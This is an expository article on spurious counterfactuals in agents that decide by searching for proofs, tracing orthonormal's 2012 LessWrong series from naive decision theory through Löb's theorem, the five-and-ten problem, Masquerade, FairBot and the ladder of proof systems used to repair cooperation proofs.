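# Spurious proofs in agents that decide by searching for proofs: orthonormal's "Halt, Melt and Catch Fire" (2012)

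## How a valid proof can mislead an agent about its own choices

On 26 August 2012, a writer using the name orthonormal published "Halt, Melt and Catch Fire" on the forum LessWrong. The post is about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In it, orthonormal withdrew a program from that April that played games against other programs by reading their code and proving things about it. While trying to write the idea out properly, orthonormal had found what looked like a fatal flaw, but later found a way to repair it. The April program was designed to address an older problem, which is that an agent that decides by searching for proofs can find a valid proof about its own options, act on it, and choose badly.

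### Deciding by proof

orthonormal laid out that difficulty in March 2012, in *Decision Theories*, Part I (2012), by way of an imaginary tournament. Programmers submit programs, which meet in pairs to play games. Each program can read the source code of its opponent and of the game. It keeps no memory from one round to the next, and its programmer wants the highest average payout.

The natural approach is to predict the opponent's move and respond to it, so each program contains an inference module, which takes a question about some piece of code and tries to prove an answer. A well-built module returns either a correct answer or "Unknown". It must sometimes return "Unknown", because for any such module there is some program whose output it will fail to deduce.

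Naive decision theory is orthonormal's name for the most obvious way to use the module. For each available move, the program tries to prove a statement of the form "if my output is this move, my payout is that much". If it proves such a statement for every move, it makes the move with the highest proven payout. Otherwise it plays its part in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. The worst possible outcome seems to be a safe but mediocre result.

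A valid proof can mislead an agent because formal logic uses the material conditional, in which "if P then Q" means only that P is false or Q is true. The statement is therefore true whenever P is false, regardless of Q. In ordinary speech, "If I took that job I would be miserable" is a claim about how things would go. Read as a material conditional, it is true if the speaker turns the job down, and so is "if I took that job I would be delighted".

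Part I applies this to a game with one player, in which output a pays $1 and output b pays $10. Here is the reasoning a programmer would hope for, beside another chain that the rules of logic equally permit:

| Intended chain | Misleading chain |
|---|---|
| (no such step) | Prove: the output is a |
| Prove: if the output is a, the payout is $1 | Prove: if the output is a, the payout is $1 |
| Prove: if the output is b, the payout is $10 | Prove: if the output is b, the payout is $0 |
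| Output b | Output a |

In the right-hand column, the program outputs a. "The output is b" is therefore false, which makes the line about $0 true. A line about $10 or a million dollars would also be true. Neither column contains a contradiction, and which one the program follows can depend on an incidental detail such as the order in which it searches for proofs.

The line about $0 is a spurious counterfactual. A sound system (one that proves only true statements) can prove it without error. The line is vacuously true because the program does not output b, so it carries no information about what b would have paid. A spurious counterfactual can concern only an action the agent does not take. If the program did output b, "if b, then $0" would have a true first half and a false second half, and no sound system could prove it.

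A commenter under Part I objected that a program considering b has already assumed b, so it could hardly also prove a without contradicting itself. That is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, including "the payout is $0". The program therefore correctly proves that if it chooses b, the payout is $0.

The table shows that the bad outcome is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome. The misleading chain begins with a proof that the output is a, and nothing so far explains how a program that has not yet decided would find such a proof.

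### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal system for whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can also express and prove statements about what a program outputs and what PA itself can prove. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement S, if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S.

One might have expected PA to prove "if S is provable, then S" for every S, as a modest statement of confidence in its own proofs. By Löb's theorem it can do so only for statements it can prove anyway. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) sketches the argument in words, using a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose PA proves "if C is provable, then C", and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then C". The argument then runs:

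1. Suppose Ψ is provable. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that Ψ is provable.
2. Put together, Ψ and "Ψ is provable" give C, so C is provable too.
3. By the starting assumption, C is then true. So if Ψ is provable, then C.
4. But that is just what Ψ asserts, and PA has now proved it. So Ψ is provable, and C follows.

Löb's theorem is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states as follows: no sufficiently strong, consistent theory can prove its own consistency. This follows from Löb's theorem when S is an absurdity such as "0 = 1". Proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system is consistent, and a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1.

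Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Some writers deal with this by imagining a halting oracle, a device that reports whether any given program ever halts. The oracle can also determine whether a statement S is provable, because a program that searches through all proofs and halts on finding one of S will halt exactly when S is provable. Other writers keep track of proof lengths. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form of the theorem, after work by Andrew Critch, which applies to finite searches once the length limit is large enough. In its example, a self-fulfilling proof is beneficial. A program that cooperates if it can prove its opponent will cooperate meets a copy of itself, each search succeeds because the other does, and both cooperate.

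### The five-and-ten problem

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out, in a comment on LessWrong, that such proofs could lead the agent that finds them to choose badly. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but if it decides by proving things about its own code, it may take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

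Demski and Garrabrant (2019) derive this for a specific program in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. The agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives the amount it picks. It first spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof.

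Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds a proof of the kind it wants, and takes the $5.
2. The universe then pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent has not taken the $10, so the second half is true as well, vacuously.
4. Hence if P is provable, P is true. All of this follows from reading the code, so the agent's own proof system can prove it.
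5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

More thinking time does not rescue the agent; the result depends on its having enough.

The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, also on LessWrong, disputes the first step. Even if P has a proof, the agent might first find a proof that favours the $10 and stop there. To rule this out, the agent would have to know that its system never proves conflicting statements, which Gödel's theorem prevents. If the agent instead looks only for this one kind of proof, the post argues, the result is uninteresting, because the agent was built so that only an argument for the $5 could influence its choice.

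The objection does not break the derivation above, because Demski and Garrabrant's agent is of that kind, and no proof in favour of the $10 can interrupt its search. But the complaint about dullness is partly fair, and *Embedded Agency* concedes that the set-up is a slight cheat. An agent that accepts any proof about its options and tries short ones first will take the $10 here, since the non-spurious proofs are very short. Whether spurious proofs threaten agents that treat their options more evenly is a separate question, which people were already arguing about in March 2012.

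### A proof searcher with a preference

In Part I orthonormal had suggested that a hostile programmer might exploit the problem, by writing an opponent whose code leads a naive program to spurious counterfactuals about every move except the one the opponent wants. Under questioning from Vladimir Nesov in the comments, orthonormal admitted that this was speculation. Then Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, proved a version of it. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, published the argument on 25 March. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose the best policy in advance. Its formal versions are the usual home of spurious proofs.)

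The construction consists of a universe U, an agent A, and a program Q that supplies A with a purported proof. U yields 5 if A takes action 1, and 10 otherwise. A checks whether the proof validly shows that some action yields a particular value and that no other action yields more. If so, A takes that action. Otherwise, A chooses by some other method, and the argument does not depend on which. An earlier draft gave A a fixed proof, but this cannot work because a proof is never long enough to contain statements about a program that takes that same proof as input. Having Q generate the proof avoids this problem.

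Let X be the statement "if A performs action 1 then U pays 5, and if A does not perform action 1 then U pays at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. X and Q can refer to each other through quining, a standard technique that lets a program refer to its own code.

1. Suppose X is provable. Q examines every proof in turn and stops for nothing else, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and hands it over.
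2. A checks the proof, finds it valid and of the right form, and performs action 1.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half begins with a false condition, so it is true too.
4. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3 by inspecting the code. It therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem X is provable. Q finds the proof, A performs action 1, and the payout is 5 when it could have been 10.

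Nothing in the agent itself favours action 1. It would have accepted an honest proof that the other action pays 10, and such a proof exists because the payoff can be read from the code of U. X and the honest statement are both theorems, and they do not conflict. Together they imply only that A performs action 1, which it does. The bias is slight and comes entirely from Q. As Nesov remarked in a comment on the post, Q differs from a normal search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and one might have expected such a search to run forever without finding anything.

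So an agent isn't safe just because its inference module is guaranteed to return only valid proofs. cousin_it added that a bad module could arise by accident. Suppose U performs a long computation before returning the 10. The non-spurious proof has to follow that computation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof can skip that branch and stays about the same length. A designer who has the module start with the actions likely to have short proofs, a seemingly harmless choice, may then get the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about the five-and-ten problem. Both arguments are informal and don't calculate proof lengths, but they cast doubt on the idea that a search must find non-spurious proofs first because they are simpler.

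### Quick fixes, and a game built to mislead

That idea is one of three repairs to naive decision theory that orthonormal considered and rejected in *Decision Theories*. Another is to forbid the program to prove any statement of the form "my output is a". This fails, even though the misleading chain opens with such a statement, because self-reference can be indirect. Under a Gödel numbering, which codes programs and proofs as numbers, a statement that appears to be only about arithmetic may amount to a statement about the program's own output. The program could prove it without detecting this, and no program can recognise every such encoding of its own inference module.

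The remaining repair is for the program to prove only how the opponent responds to each move, then look up the payouts in a table. orthonormal could see no way to exploit this in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Someone has to supply the table, because the program cannot safely work out the payouts from the game's code. Spurious counterfactuals about the opponent also remain possible, and could lead the program to defect against its own copy or to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, one box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in a second, closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take the closed box alone.

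Against the hope that honest proofs come first, Part I cites cousin_it's result and also a second one, by a commenter called gRR, in which the inference module is good and the game is malicious. This would be the more worrying result, since a programmer can choose the module but not the game. The comments under cousin_it's post do not bear it out. orthonormal had asked there whether someone could rewrite U so that an agent which tries proofs in order of length, and acts on the first suitable one, always meets a particular spurious proof first. gRR made several attempts:

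- In the first, U itself searches for the spurious proof and adjusts its payouts if it finds one. cousin_it replied that Löb's theorem does not apply, since the agent might find a different proof earlier.
- gRR then had U falsify any rival proof by changing the payout that the proof predicted. This works only if the agent can assume that its proof system is consistent, and it cannot.
- A version with two separate searches failed by gRR's own account. U would never get past the first search, whichever agent it faced.
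- In the last, U reasons in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and looks for a proof that the agent performs action 1. gRR gave an eleven-step derivation ending in Löb's theorem.

cousin_it questioned the second step of that derivation. There gRR infers, from the claim that some payout figure makes action 1 look best, that no figure makes any other action look best. cousin_it offered a case in which both claims hold, and gRR did not answer. The objection is sound, and it reaches further than the one case. Because the claims are built from material conditionals, a suitable figure always exists for each of them, whatever the agent does and whatever the game pays, so the step fails for every agent and every game. None of gRR's versions survived the thread as a proof, although the text of Part I still credits gRR with one. A malicious game of this kind may yet exist.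 What cousin_it established is narrower: a valid but selective proof searcher can steer an agent that trusts it.

That led orthonormal to give up on naive decision theory. A designer could respond with the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take. orthonormal's series instead kept the inference module unchanged and changed the questions that the program uses it to answer.

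## Timeless decision theory written as a program, April 2012

The new questions rely on substitution, which orthonormal introduced in *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part II* (2012) and built into a version of timeless decision theory in Part III, published on 14 April. The setting is still a tournament, in which a program X plays a program Y in a game G. The payouts, U to X's programmer and V to Y's, depend only on the two programs' outputs.

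A naive program evaluates its moves by proving statements about its own output. In Part II, X instead substitutes a pair of moves for the players' outputs in the game's code and calculates the result. That result holds whatever X eventually does. A comment under Part II compares a calculator that works out 2 + 3 with one that predicts what it will display for 2 + 3. The second calculator could consistently answer 42, because displaying 42 would make the prediction correct.

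Once X has the payoffs, it can try to deduce Y's move and play the best reply, or a Nash equilibrium move if the deduction fails. orthonormal presents this as causal decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as having no effect on other agents' predictions of it. The program is un-exploitable in the sense that either X gets at least its payoff in the equilibrium that is worst for X, or Y gets no more than Y's payoff in that equilibrium. But the program defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against a copy of itself. A programmer could add a rule to cooperate with any opponent whose code is identical, but orthonormal wanted cooperation to follow from a general principle. A program with that rule would also still defect against opponents with different code that were willing to cooperate.

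Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under TDT, an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, wherever that computation runs or is simulated. A formal version had to specify how the agent works out what depends on that output. In the tournament, the agent had to cooperate with its copy and take one box in Newcomb's problem, but still defect against unconditional cooperators.

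### Imitating the best constant strategy

orthonormal built the program in three stages. The pseudocode here is a reconstruction from the prose of Part III. In the opening stage, X looks for the fixed move that does best against Y:

```
X(G, Y):
    for each action x_i:
        let A_i be the program that always outputs x_i
        try to deduce Y's output against A_i
        let u_i be the payoff A_i gets
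    output the x_i with the highest u_i
    (if the deductions fail, output a Nash equilibrium move)
```

In the tournament version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor P is another program, and it fills the closed box only if it deduces that its opponent will take only that box. Suppose the open box holds 1 and a full closed box holds 100. The program that always takes only the closed box gets 100, and the one that always takes both gets 1. Both are simple enough for P to predict, so X can deduce these payoffs, and it takes only the closed box.

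X then gets 100, provided P can also deduce what X does. However, X is more complicated than the constant programs, and P may be able to predict them but not X. In that case X takes only the closed box, which is empty, and gets nothing instead of the 1 it would have got by taking both.

X also fails against its own copy, Y, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and a lone cooperator gets 0. X has to deduce what Y would do against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects. Y would defect against the first to get 11 rather than 10, and against the second to get 1 rather than 0. X therefore scores cooperation at 0 and defection at 1, and defects. Y does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 10.

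### The sanity check

To deal with the Newcomb failure, orthonormal added a step before the final output:

```
    try to deduce: U(x_i, Y's output against X) >= u_i
    if this succeeds, output x_i
    otherwise, output a Nash equilibrium move
```

In this sanity check, X tries to prove that Y's response to X itself is at least as good as Y's response to the simple program X imitates, instead of assuming that Y will treat the two alike. X now takes one box only if it can deduce that P is powerful enough to foresee that choice. The check also makes the program un-exploitable again in the sense of Part II. It doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where X still has only the two constant programs to imitate and Y defects against both.

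### Imitating agents that respond

The last stage gives X more programs to imitate. For every function f from Y's possible moves to X's possible moves, orthonormal defines an agent A_f that tries to deduce what Y will do against it, then plays the move that f assigns to Y's move. If Y has m possible moves and X has n, there are n^m such functions. The resulting agents include the constant programs and Newcomb's predictor.

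```
A_f(G, Y):
    if f is constant, output that move
    try to deduce Y's output against A_f
    if it is y_j, output f(y_j)
    otherwise, output a Nash equilibrium move

X(G, Y):
    for each function f:
        try to deduce what A_f and Y output against each other
        let u_f be the payoff A_f gets
    take the f with the highest u_f
    try to deduce: U(A_f's output, Y's output against X) >= u_f
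    if this succeeds, output what A_f outputs against Y
    otherwise, output a Nash equilibrium move
```

The Prisoner's Dilemma has four such agents. The last column gives the payoff each should get against a copy of the final program, assuming a sufficiently powerful inference module.

| Agent | Answer to cooperation | Answer to defection | Payoff against the final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 |
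| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| NewcombBot | Cooperate | Defect | 10 |
| AntiNewcombBot | Defect | Cooperate | At most 1 |

The final program defects against both constant agents and against AntiNewcombBot, which rewards defection. NewcombBot cooperates only if it can deduce that its opponent will cooperate, much as the predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the player will take one box. The final program therefore cooperates with NewcombBot for the same reason that it takes one box.

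When X meets its copy Y, then, the best agent to imitate is NewcombBot, with a payoff of 10. X will cooperate if its sanity check succeeds, and Y is in the same position. X is trying to prove a statement S, which here comes down to "Y cooperates against X". Y is trying to prove the mirror image T, "X cooperates against Y". The argument that both succeed uses Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose S has a proof. X's sanity check finds it, and X cooperates.
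2. T is therefore true. Y's proof system can verify the proof of S and retrace step 1, so it proves T as well.
3. Y's sanity check succeeds and Y cooperates, which makes S true.
4. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem S is provable, and both programs cooperate.

Part III concludes directly from the truth of T that Y's check succeeds. A commenter objected that Y has to prove T, which requires also proving that X will find the proof of S. The second sentence of step 2 fills this gap, as long as the two programs use the same proof system or each can reason about the other's. That sentence also assumes that Y can prove which agent X has chosen to imitate, and the flaw that orthonormal reported in August was in this assumption.

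### Nesov's footnote

Vladimir Nesov pointed out a different gap, in step 1, and orthonormal added a footnote about it. Even if S has a proof, X's search may stop before reaching it, and no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is provable. The footnote gives three ways out:

- An oracle for provability could perform the check. The players would then no longer be algorithms.
- The programmer could prove a limit on the length of the shortest proof of S, and let the search run at least that far.
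- X could go on searching forever. It would then never move at all in many games, including any in which S is false.

The program can run and always give an answer only if proof length is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) later supplied a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which makes cooperation between bounded versions of NewcombBot plausible. But orthonormal's program must also prove which agent is best to imitate.

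### Where the program's own output comes back in

orthonormal thought the design avoided spurious counterfactuals because X asks how Y would act against some simpler agent, and never what would follow from X's own moves. This is true of the search through the A_f. It holds even when Y is a copy of X, since what the copy does against NewcombBot is a separate matter from what X does against the copy.

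The sanity check is different because Y's output against X can depend on what Y proves about X's output, and X's output depends on whether the check succeeds. X is again trying to prove a statement whose truth may depend on its own decision, and Löbian cooperation requires this circularity.

The circle is less dangerous here than in naive decision theory because S is not an "if my output is this" statement, so it can't be true merely because X does something else. If a sound module proves S, X will get at least u_f by making the move that A_f makes.

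Self-fulfilling proofs of unconditional statements can still do harm, as a footnote in Part II shows. Suppose X cooperates whenever it can prove that its output equals Y's, and Y always cooperates. A proof that the outputs are equal would make X cooperate, which would make them equal, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. X then gets 10 when it could have gotten 11 by defecting. The April program is meant to avoid this by comparing payoffs before it runs the check. Against an unconditional cooperator, DefectBot gets 11, so X only tries to confirm that it can defect and get the same.

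### Deals between programs

orthonormal describes each A_f as a deal that X might offer: if I deduce that you are doing this, I will do that. X finds the deal it likes best among those Y would accept from an A_f, and the sanity check establishes whether Y accepts it from X. The programs do this by predicting each other, without exchanging messages. orthonormal thought this justified the name TDT, since Yudkowsky had described TDT as cooperating exactly when the opponent would take one box with the TDT agent as predictor.

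In a comment under "Halt, Melt and Catch Fire", orthonormal shows what happens to a version without the check, called TrustingBot. A full TDT program cooperates with NewcombBot, so TrustingBot imitates NewcombBot and cooperates. But TrustingBot's move depends only on how its opponent treats the imitated agents, so the TDT program can defect against TrustingBot without penalty, and it gets the 11.

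X applies the check only to its favourite deal, so two programs with different favourites will fail to agree, even if each would have accepted a compromise from an A_f. A commenter noted that a less ambitious deal might pass the check and still beat the Nash equilibrium. orthonormal agreed, and left bargaining for a later post.

### Objections to the tournament

Another commenter objected that the program needs someone to divide the world in advance into the agent (X), other agents (Y) and "dumb matter" (G). The commenter argued that the world doesn't divide this cleanly, and that a theory that relies on the division should at least acknowledge the problem of recognising oneself and others. The thread contains no answer from orthonormal. The commenter later wrote that the two had discussed the objection by email, but that orthonormal hadn't found a very good answer.

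orthonormal's program depends on a particular division of the world, even if every decision theory may start from some division. X has to know where its own code appears in Y's input to replace it with the code of A_f. Formal versions of updateless decision theory can avoid this requirement by giving the agent a single program for the whole world and leaving it to prove where its output matters, but cousin_it had found spurious proofs in that setting. *Embedded Agency* later treated the difficulty as general, because a real agent is a physical system made of parts and its environment is not a function that takes its action as input.

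Other commenters questioned how much the program had achieved. One wrote that the real game is between the programmers, who each know that the other's code will run exactly as submitted. Submitting a program is therefore a binding commitment, and game theorists have long known that such commitments resolve most dilemmas. Vaniver similarly argued that causal decision theory has no trouble here if the decision is what code to write, because the submitted code affects the opponent's output. orthonormal replied that causal decision theory, as Part II defines it, treats its output as separate from everything else, so an agent following it would still prefer to submit a program that always defects.

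The commitment objection is right about the setting, but that doesn't make the program trivial. Being able to commit doesn't settle which commitment to write, and a rule that recognises only identical code is a poor one. One reply in the thread made a similar point, betting that some game theorists would have expected nothing better than such a rule even with full access to code. A comment under Part II treats binding commitment as an advantage. In its example, two parliaments could pass laws, in the role of X and Y, that tie each country's emissions cuts to the other's.

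The objector had also asked how a real agent could be certain of another's code. The closest Part III comes to an answer is a speculation that Cold War spies gave each government some view of the other's planning and may have helped to prevent a nuclear war. Programmers have since held tournaments in which programs can read each other's code, but a program can do this without proving anything about its opponent. In AXRP episode *49* (2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries relied on simple text checks, such as whether the opponent's code contained a particular word.

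## The flaw reported in August 2012 and its repair

Over the summer of 2012, orthonormal discussed the April program with Yudkowsky, Slepnev, Nesov and others. When they tried to formalise the argument that the program cooperates with its copy, the argument failed. *Decision Theories, Part 3.5*, the post of 26 August, explains why. orthonormal no longer thought the program deserved to be called TDT and renamed it Masquerade, because it tries on simpler agents as if they were masks and then plays as the one that does best.

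### Masquerade and its masks

The masks are slightly less general than the agents A_f of April. Each looks for a proof of a single statement about its opponent:

```
Mask(Y):
    look for a proof that Y makes move b against this mask
    if there is one, output move a
    otherwise, output move a'
```

The choice of b, a and a' determines the mask, and if a and a' are the same move, the mask is a constant strategy. The most important mask is FairBot, which has much the same role as NewcombBot did in April. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates against it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 10 when it could have got 11 by defecting.

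Masquerade chooses among these masks in the same way that the April program chose among the A_f, and it uses the same sanity check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Masquerade defects if the check fails. The programs can search for proofs either by consulting a halting oracle or by examining all proofs up to some length.

### The proof that FairBot cannot find

The failure appears when Masquerade plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot. Both should cooperate and get 10. For that to happen, each has to prove that the other cooperates:

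1. Masquerade finds that the CooperateBot and FairBot masks each get 10 against FairBot. It then tries to prove that FairBot cooperates with Masquerade itself.
2. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that Masquerade cooperates.
3. To prove this, FairBot has to show that Masquerade picks a mask that cooperates. It must therefore rule out that some other mask gets 11, by defecting while FairBot cooperates.
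4. No mask can do this, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too. But this reasoning assumes that FairBot's proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the system cannot prove that unless it is inconsistent.

An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that some mask scores 11 against FairBot, and Masquerade would then pick that mask and defect. FairBot cannot rule this out, so it finds no proof that Masquerade cooperates, and it defects. Masquerade's sanity check fails and it defects too, so each gets 1 instead of 10.

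The same gap undermines the argument that two copies of Masquerade cooperate. Each copy was supposed to choose the FairBot mask because it could prove that the other cooperates with FairBot.

Masquerade loses the better payoff because cooperation depends on a true statement that has no proof in the system the programs use. This failure differs from the five-and-ten problem in that Masquerade never acts on a spurious counterfactual. The sanity check still works as a safeguard, since Masquerade falls back on defection and FairBot cannot exploit it.

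### Repairs that failed

A more powerful FairBot would solve half the problem. If its search went far enough beyond Masquerade's, it could examine every proof that Masquerade might find and confirm that none favours an exploiting mask. But Masquerade also has to reason about a copy of itself, and neither copy can be more powerful than the other. orthonormal tried giving Masquerade a weak oracle for the search through masks and a stronger one for the masks and the sanity check. That version cooperates with FairBot but not with itself, because the weak oracle cannot prove that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate.

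Another idea was to have every program act on the first proof it finds. A system may be unable to prove that no contrary proof exists, but with enough deductive power it can prove that a given proof comes first in a fixed order. This works only if every search finds a proof, which doesn't happen when the masks AntiFairBot and FairBot meet. AntiFairBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Neither finds a proof of the other's cooperation, so AntiFairBot cooperates and FairBot defects. AntiFairBot gets 0, the worst payoff in the game, but programs with equally powerful oracles cannot even prove that it doesn't get 11.

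Orthonormal considered leaving out AntiFairBot because no realistic opponent makes it a better mask than both FairBot and DefectBot. But Masquerade needs at least FairBot and DefectBot, and FairBot cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. It can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but FairBot itself defects only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent system would have such a proof.

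FairBot could instead look for proofs of both cooperation and defection, and match whichever move it proves first. It might then prove mutual defection when it plays a copy of itself. A commenter asked whether this would make the proof system inconsistent, since the copies can also prove that they cooperate. It would not, because the order of the search is part of the program, so the two proofs are about different programs.

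In the comments, orthonormal tried a FairBot that spends a long time looking only for proofs of cooperation before also looking for proofs of defection. This FairBot cooperates with its copy and provably defects against DefectBot. But the proof for Masquerade did not get past the sanity check, because the system could not rule out that FairBot might find a proof that Masquerade defects that is shorter than any proof that it cooperates.

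Another commenter proposed avoiding the circle with a program that works out what its opponent does against CooperateBot and does the same. Two copies of this program cooperate without relying on Löb's theorem. But the program also cooperates with CooperateBot, and its proposer acknowledged that a suitable opponent could beat it. orthonormal was unwilling to give up the 11, because playing well against constant strategies amounts to winning one-player games.

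### A ladder of proof systems

orthonormal, in *Decision Theories, Part 3.75* (2012), found a way to make the idea of acting on early proofs work. The repair uses a series of increasingly strong systems. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds an axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. None of these systems proves its own consistency, but each can rely on the consistency of those below it.

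FairBot now climbs this ladder, looking for a proof of cooperation before a proof of defection at each level:

```
FairBot(Y):
    for each system S in PA, PA+1, ..., up to a fixed limit:
        if S proves that Y cooperates against FairBot, cooperate
        if S proves that Y defects against FairBot, defect
    defect
```

Masquerade considers only the two masks it needs, which excludes the troublesome AntiFairBot:

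```
Masquerade(Y):
    for each mask in DefectBot, FairBot:
        climb the ladder until some system proves what
            the mask and Y do against each other
        record both moves and the mask's payoff
    choose the mask with the higher payoff
    if that payoff is better than mutual defection:
        climb the ladder looking for a proof that Y makes
            its recorded move against Masquerade
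        if there is one, make the mask's recorded move
    defect
```

A later commenter asked why the programs try weaker proof systems first, since each system proves everything that the weaker ones do. The order matters because a program stops at the weakest system that gives it an answer, and a slightly stronger system can then prove what the program did. The old FairBot had to exhaust its search before defecting against DefectBot, so it could not prove what Masquerade would choose.

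The proof builds up from the simplest pairings:

| Result | Proved in |
|---|---|
| DefectBot defects against everyone | PA |
| FairBot cooperates with itself | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot cooperate with each other | PA+3 |
| Masquerade cooperates with itself | PA+4 |

PA+1 can now prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it proves that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot must reach the line that makes it defect.

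The results about cooperation rely on what orthonormal calls a Löbian cycle. Suppose a system proves "if A is provable, then B" and "if B is provable, then A". It then proves both A and B. Benja Fallenstein gave a short argument for this in the comments. If "A and B" is provable, then each part is provable, so by the two assumptions both are true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

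### A gap in the new proof

For Masquerade and FairBot, one half of the cycle is straightforward. PA+3 can prove that Masquerade reaches the sanity check with mutual cooperation as its best result, so if PA+3 proves that FairBot cooperates, Masquerade cooperates too. The other half is that if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, FairBot cooperates too. FairBot might not cooperate if a weaker system had already proved that Masquerade defects. orthonormal asserted that PA+3 could rule this out. Wei Dai objected that this would make PA+3 inconsistent, which PA+3 cannot rule out.

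Fallenstein closed the gap with an argument that PA+3 can carry out, assuming that an oracle answers the questions about provability:

1. Suppose PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects.
2. FairBot must have stopped at a proof, in PA+2 or a weaker system, that Masquerade defects.
3. Masquerade does then defect. If its sanity check had succeeded, PA+2 could have verified this and proved that Masquerade cooperates, and PA+2 would be inconsistent. PA+3 has an axiom that it isn't.
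4. Since the sanity check failed, PA+3 does not prove that FairBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+3 must be consistent.
5. But PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, and by step 2 it also proves that Masquerade defects. This contradicts step 4, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

PA+3 derives its own consistency only from a supposition that turns out to be false. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, which rules out an outright proof. orthonormal worked through the argument and accepted it.

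With this in place, PA+4 can prove that two copies of Masquerade each choose the FairBot mask and reach the sanity check. Another Löbian cycle makes both checks succeed, and each copy gets 10. orthonormal later added a note at the top of Part III saying that its main result was flawed as written but there was a fix.

### How far the repair reaches

Wei Dai also pointed out that a Löbian cycle can fail when proofs have a maximum length. A system might be able to prove the two conditional statements within the limit but not A and B themselves. Fallenstein replied that this problem disappears if a halting oracle decides what is provable. The post proves cooperation for idealised agents that consult such oracles, and orthonormal promised a later version with the explicit limits on proof length that an ordinary program would need.

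The construction may not have needed to be so elaborate. Wei Dai offered a much simpler program, OpportunisticBot, which searches twice for a proof that its opponent cooperates. It defects if a short search succeeds, cooperates if only a much longer one succeeds, and defects if both fail. This lets it exploit simple cooperators and still cooperate with its copy.

orthonormal replied with an opponent that always cooperates, but only after a pointless check of whether PA+1 proves that 2 + 2 = 3. The delay hides its cooperation from the short search, so OpportunisticBot cooperates with it, while Masquerade defects and gets 11. Wei Dai then described a slow version of FairBot with which OpportunisticBot would cooperate and Masquerade, as written, would not. orthonormal conceded the example but thought that running out of time was a more acceptable fault. OpportunisticBot sometimes does worse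 because it has searched for too long, and Masquerade does not.

orthonormal hoped to show that Masquerade was optimal in the sense that its only regrets would be of this out-of-time kind. A program called StupidBot disproved this. It cooperates with any opponent that PA+4 can prove cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade qualifies, and the two cooperate. But StupidBot doesn't look at how Masquerade treats StupidBot, so Masquerade could have defected and got 11.

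Programs can cooperate without identical proof systems, at least in the simple case of FairBot. An example in the comments pairs a FairBot that uses PA plus a statement PA cannot decide with one that uses PA plus the negation of that statement. Each system contains all of PA, and PA can prove this, so the Löbian cycle works in PA and both cooperate.

### PrudentBot

In April 2013, Patrick LaVictoire (orthonormal) returned to the problem with five co-authors, including Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. His *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) announced their paper and described a remaining defect in Masquerade. The repair had made Masquerade cooperate with its copy and with a new FairBot, but Masquerade and the original FairBot, the pair that exposed the flaw in August, still defected against each other. The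 original FairBot searches for proofs in PA alone, and PA cannot rule out that one of Masquerade's masks exploits this FairBot.

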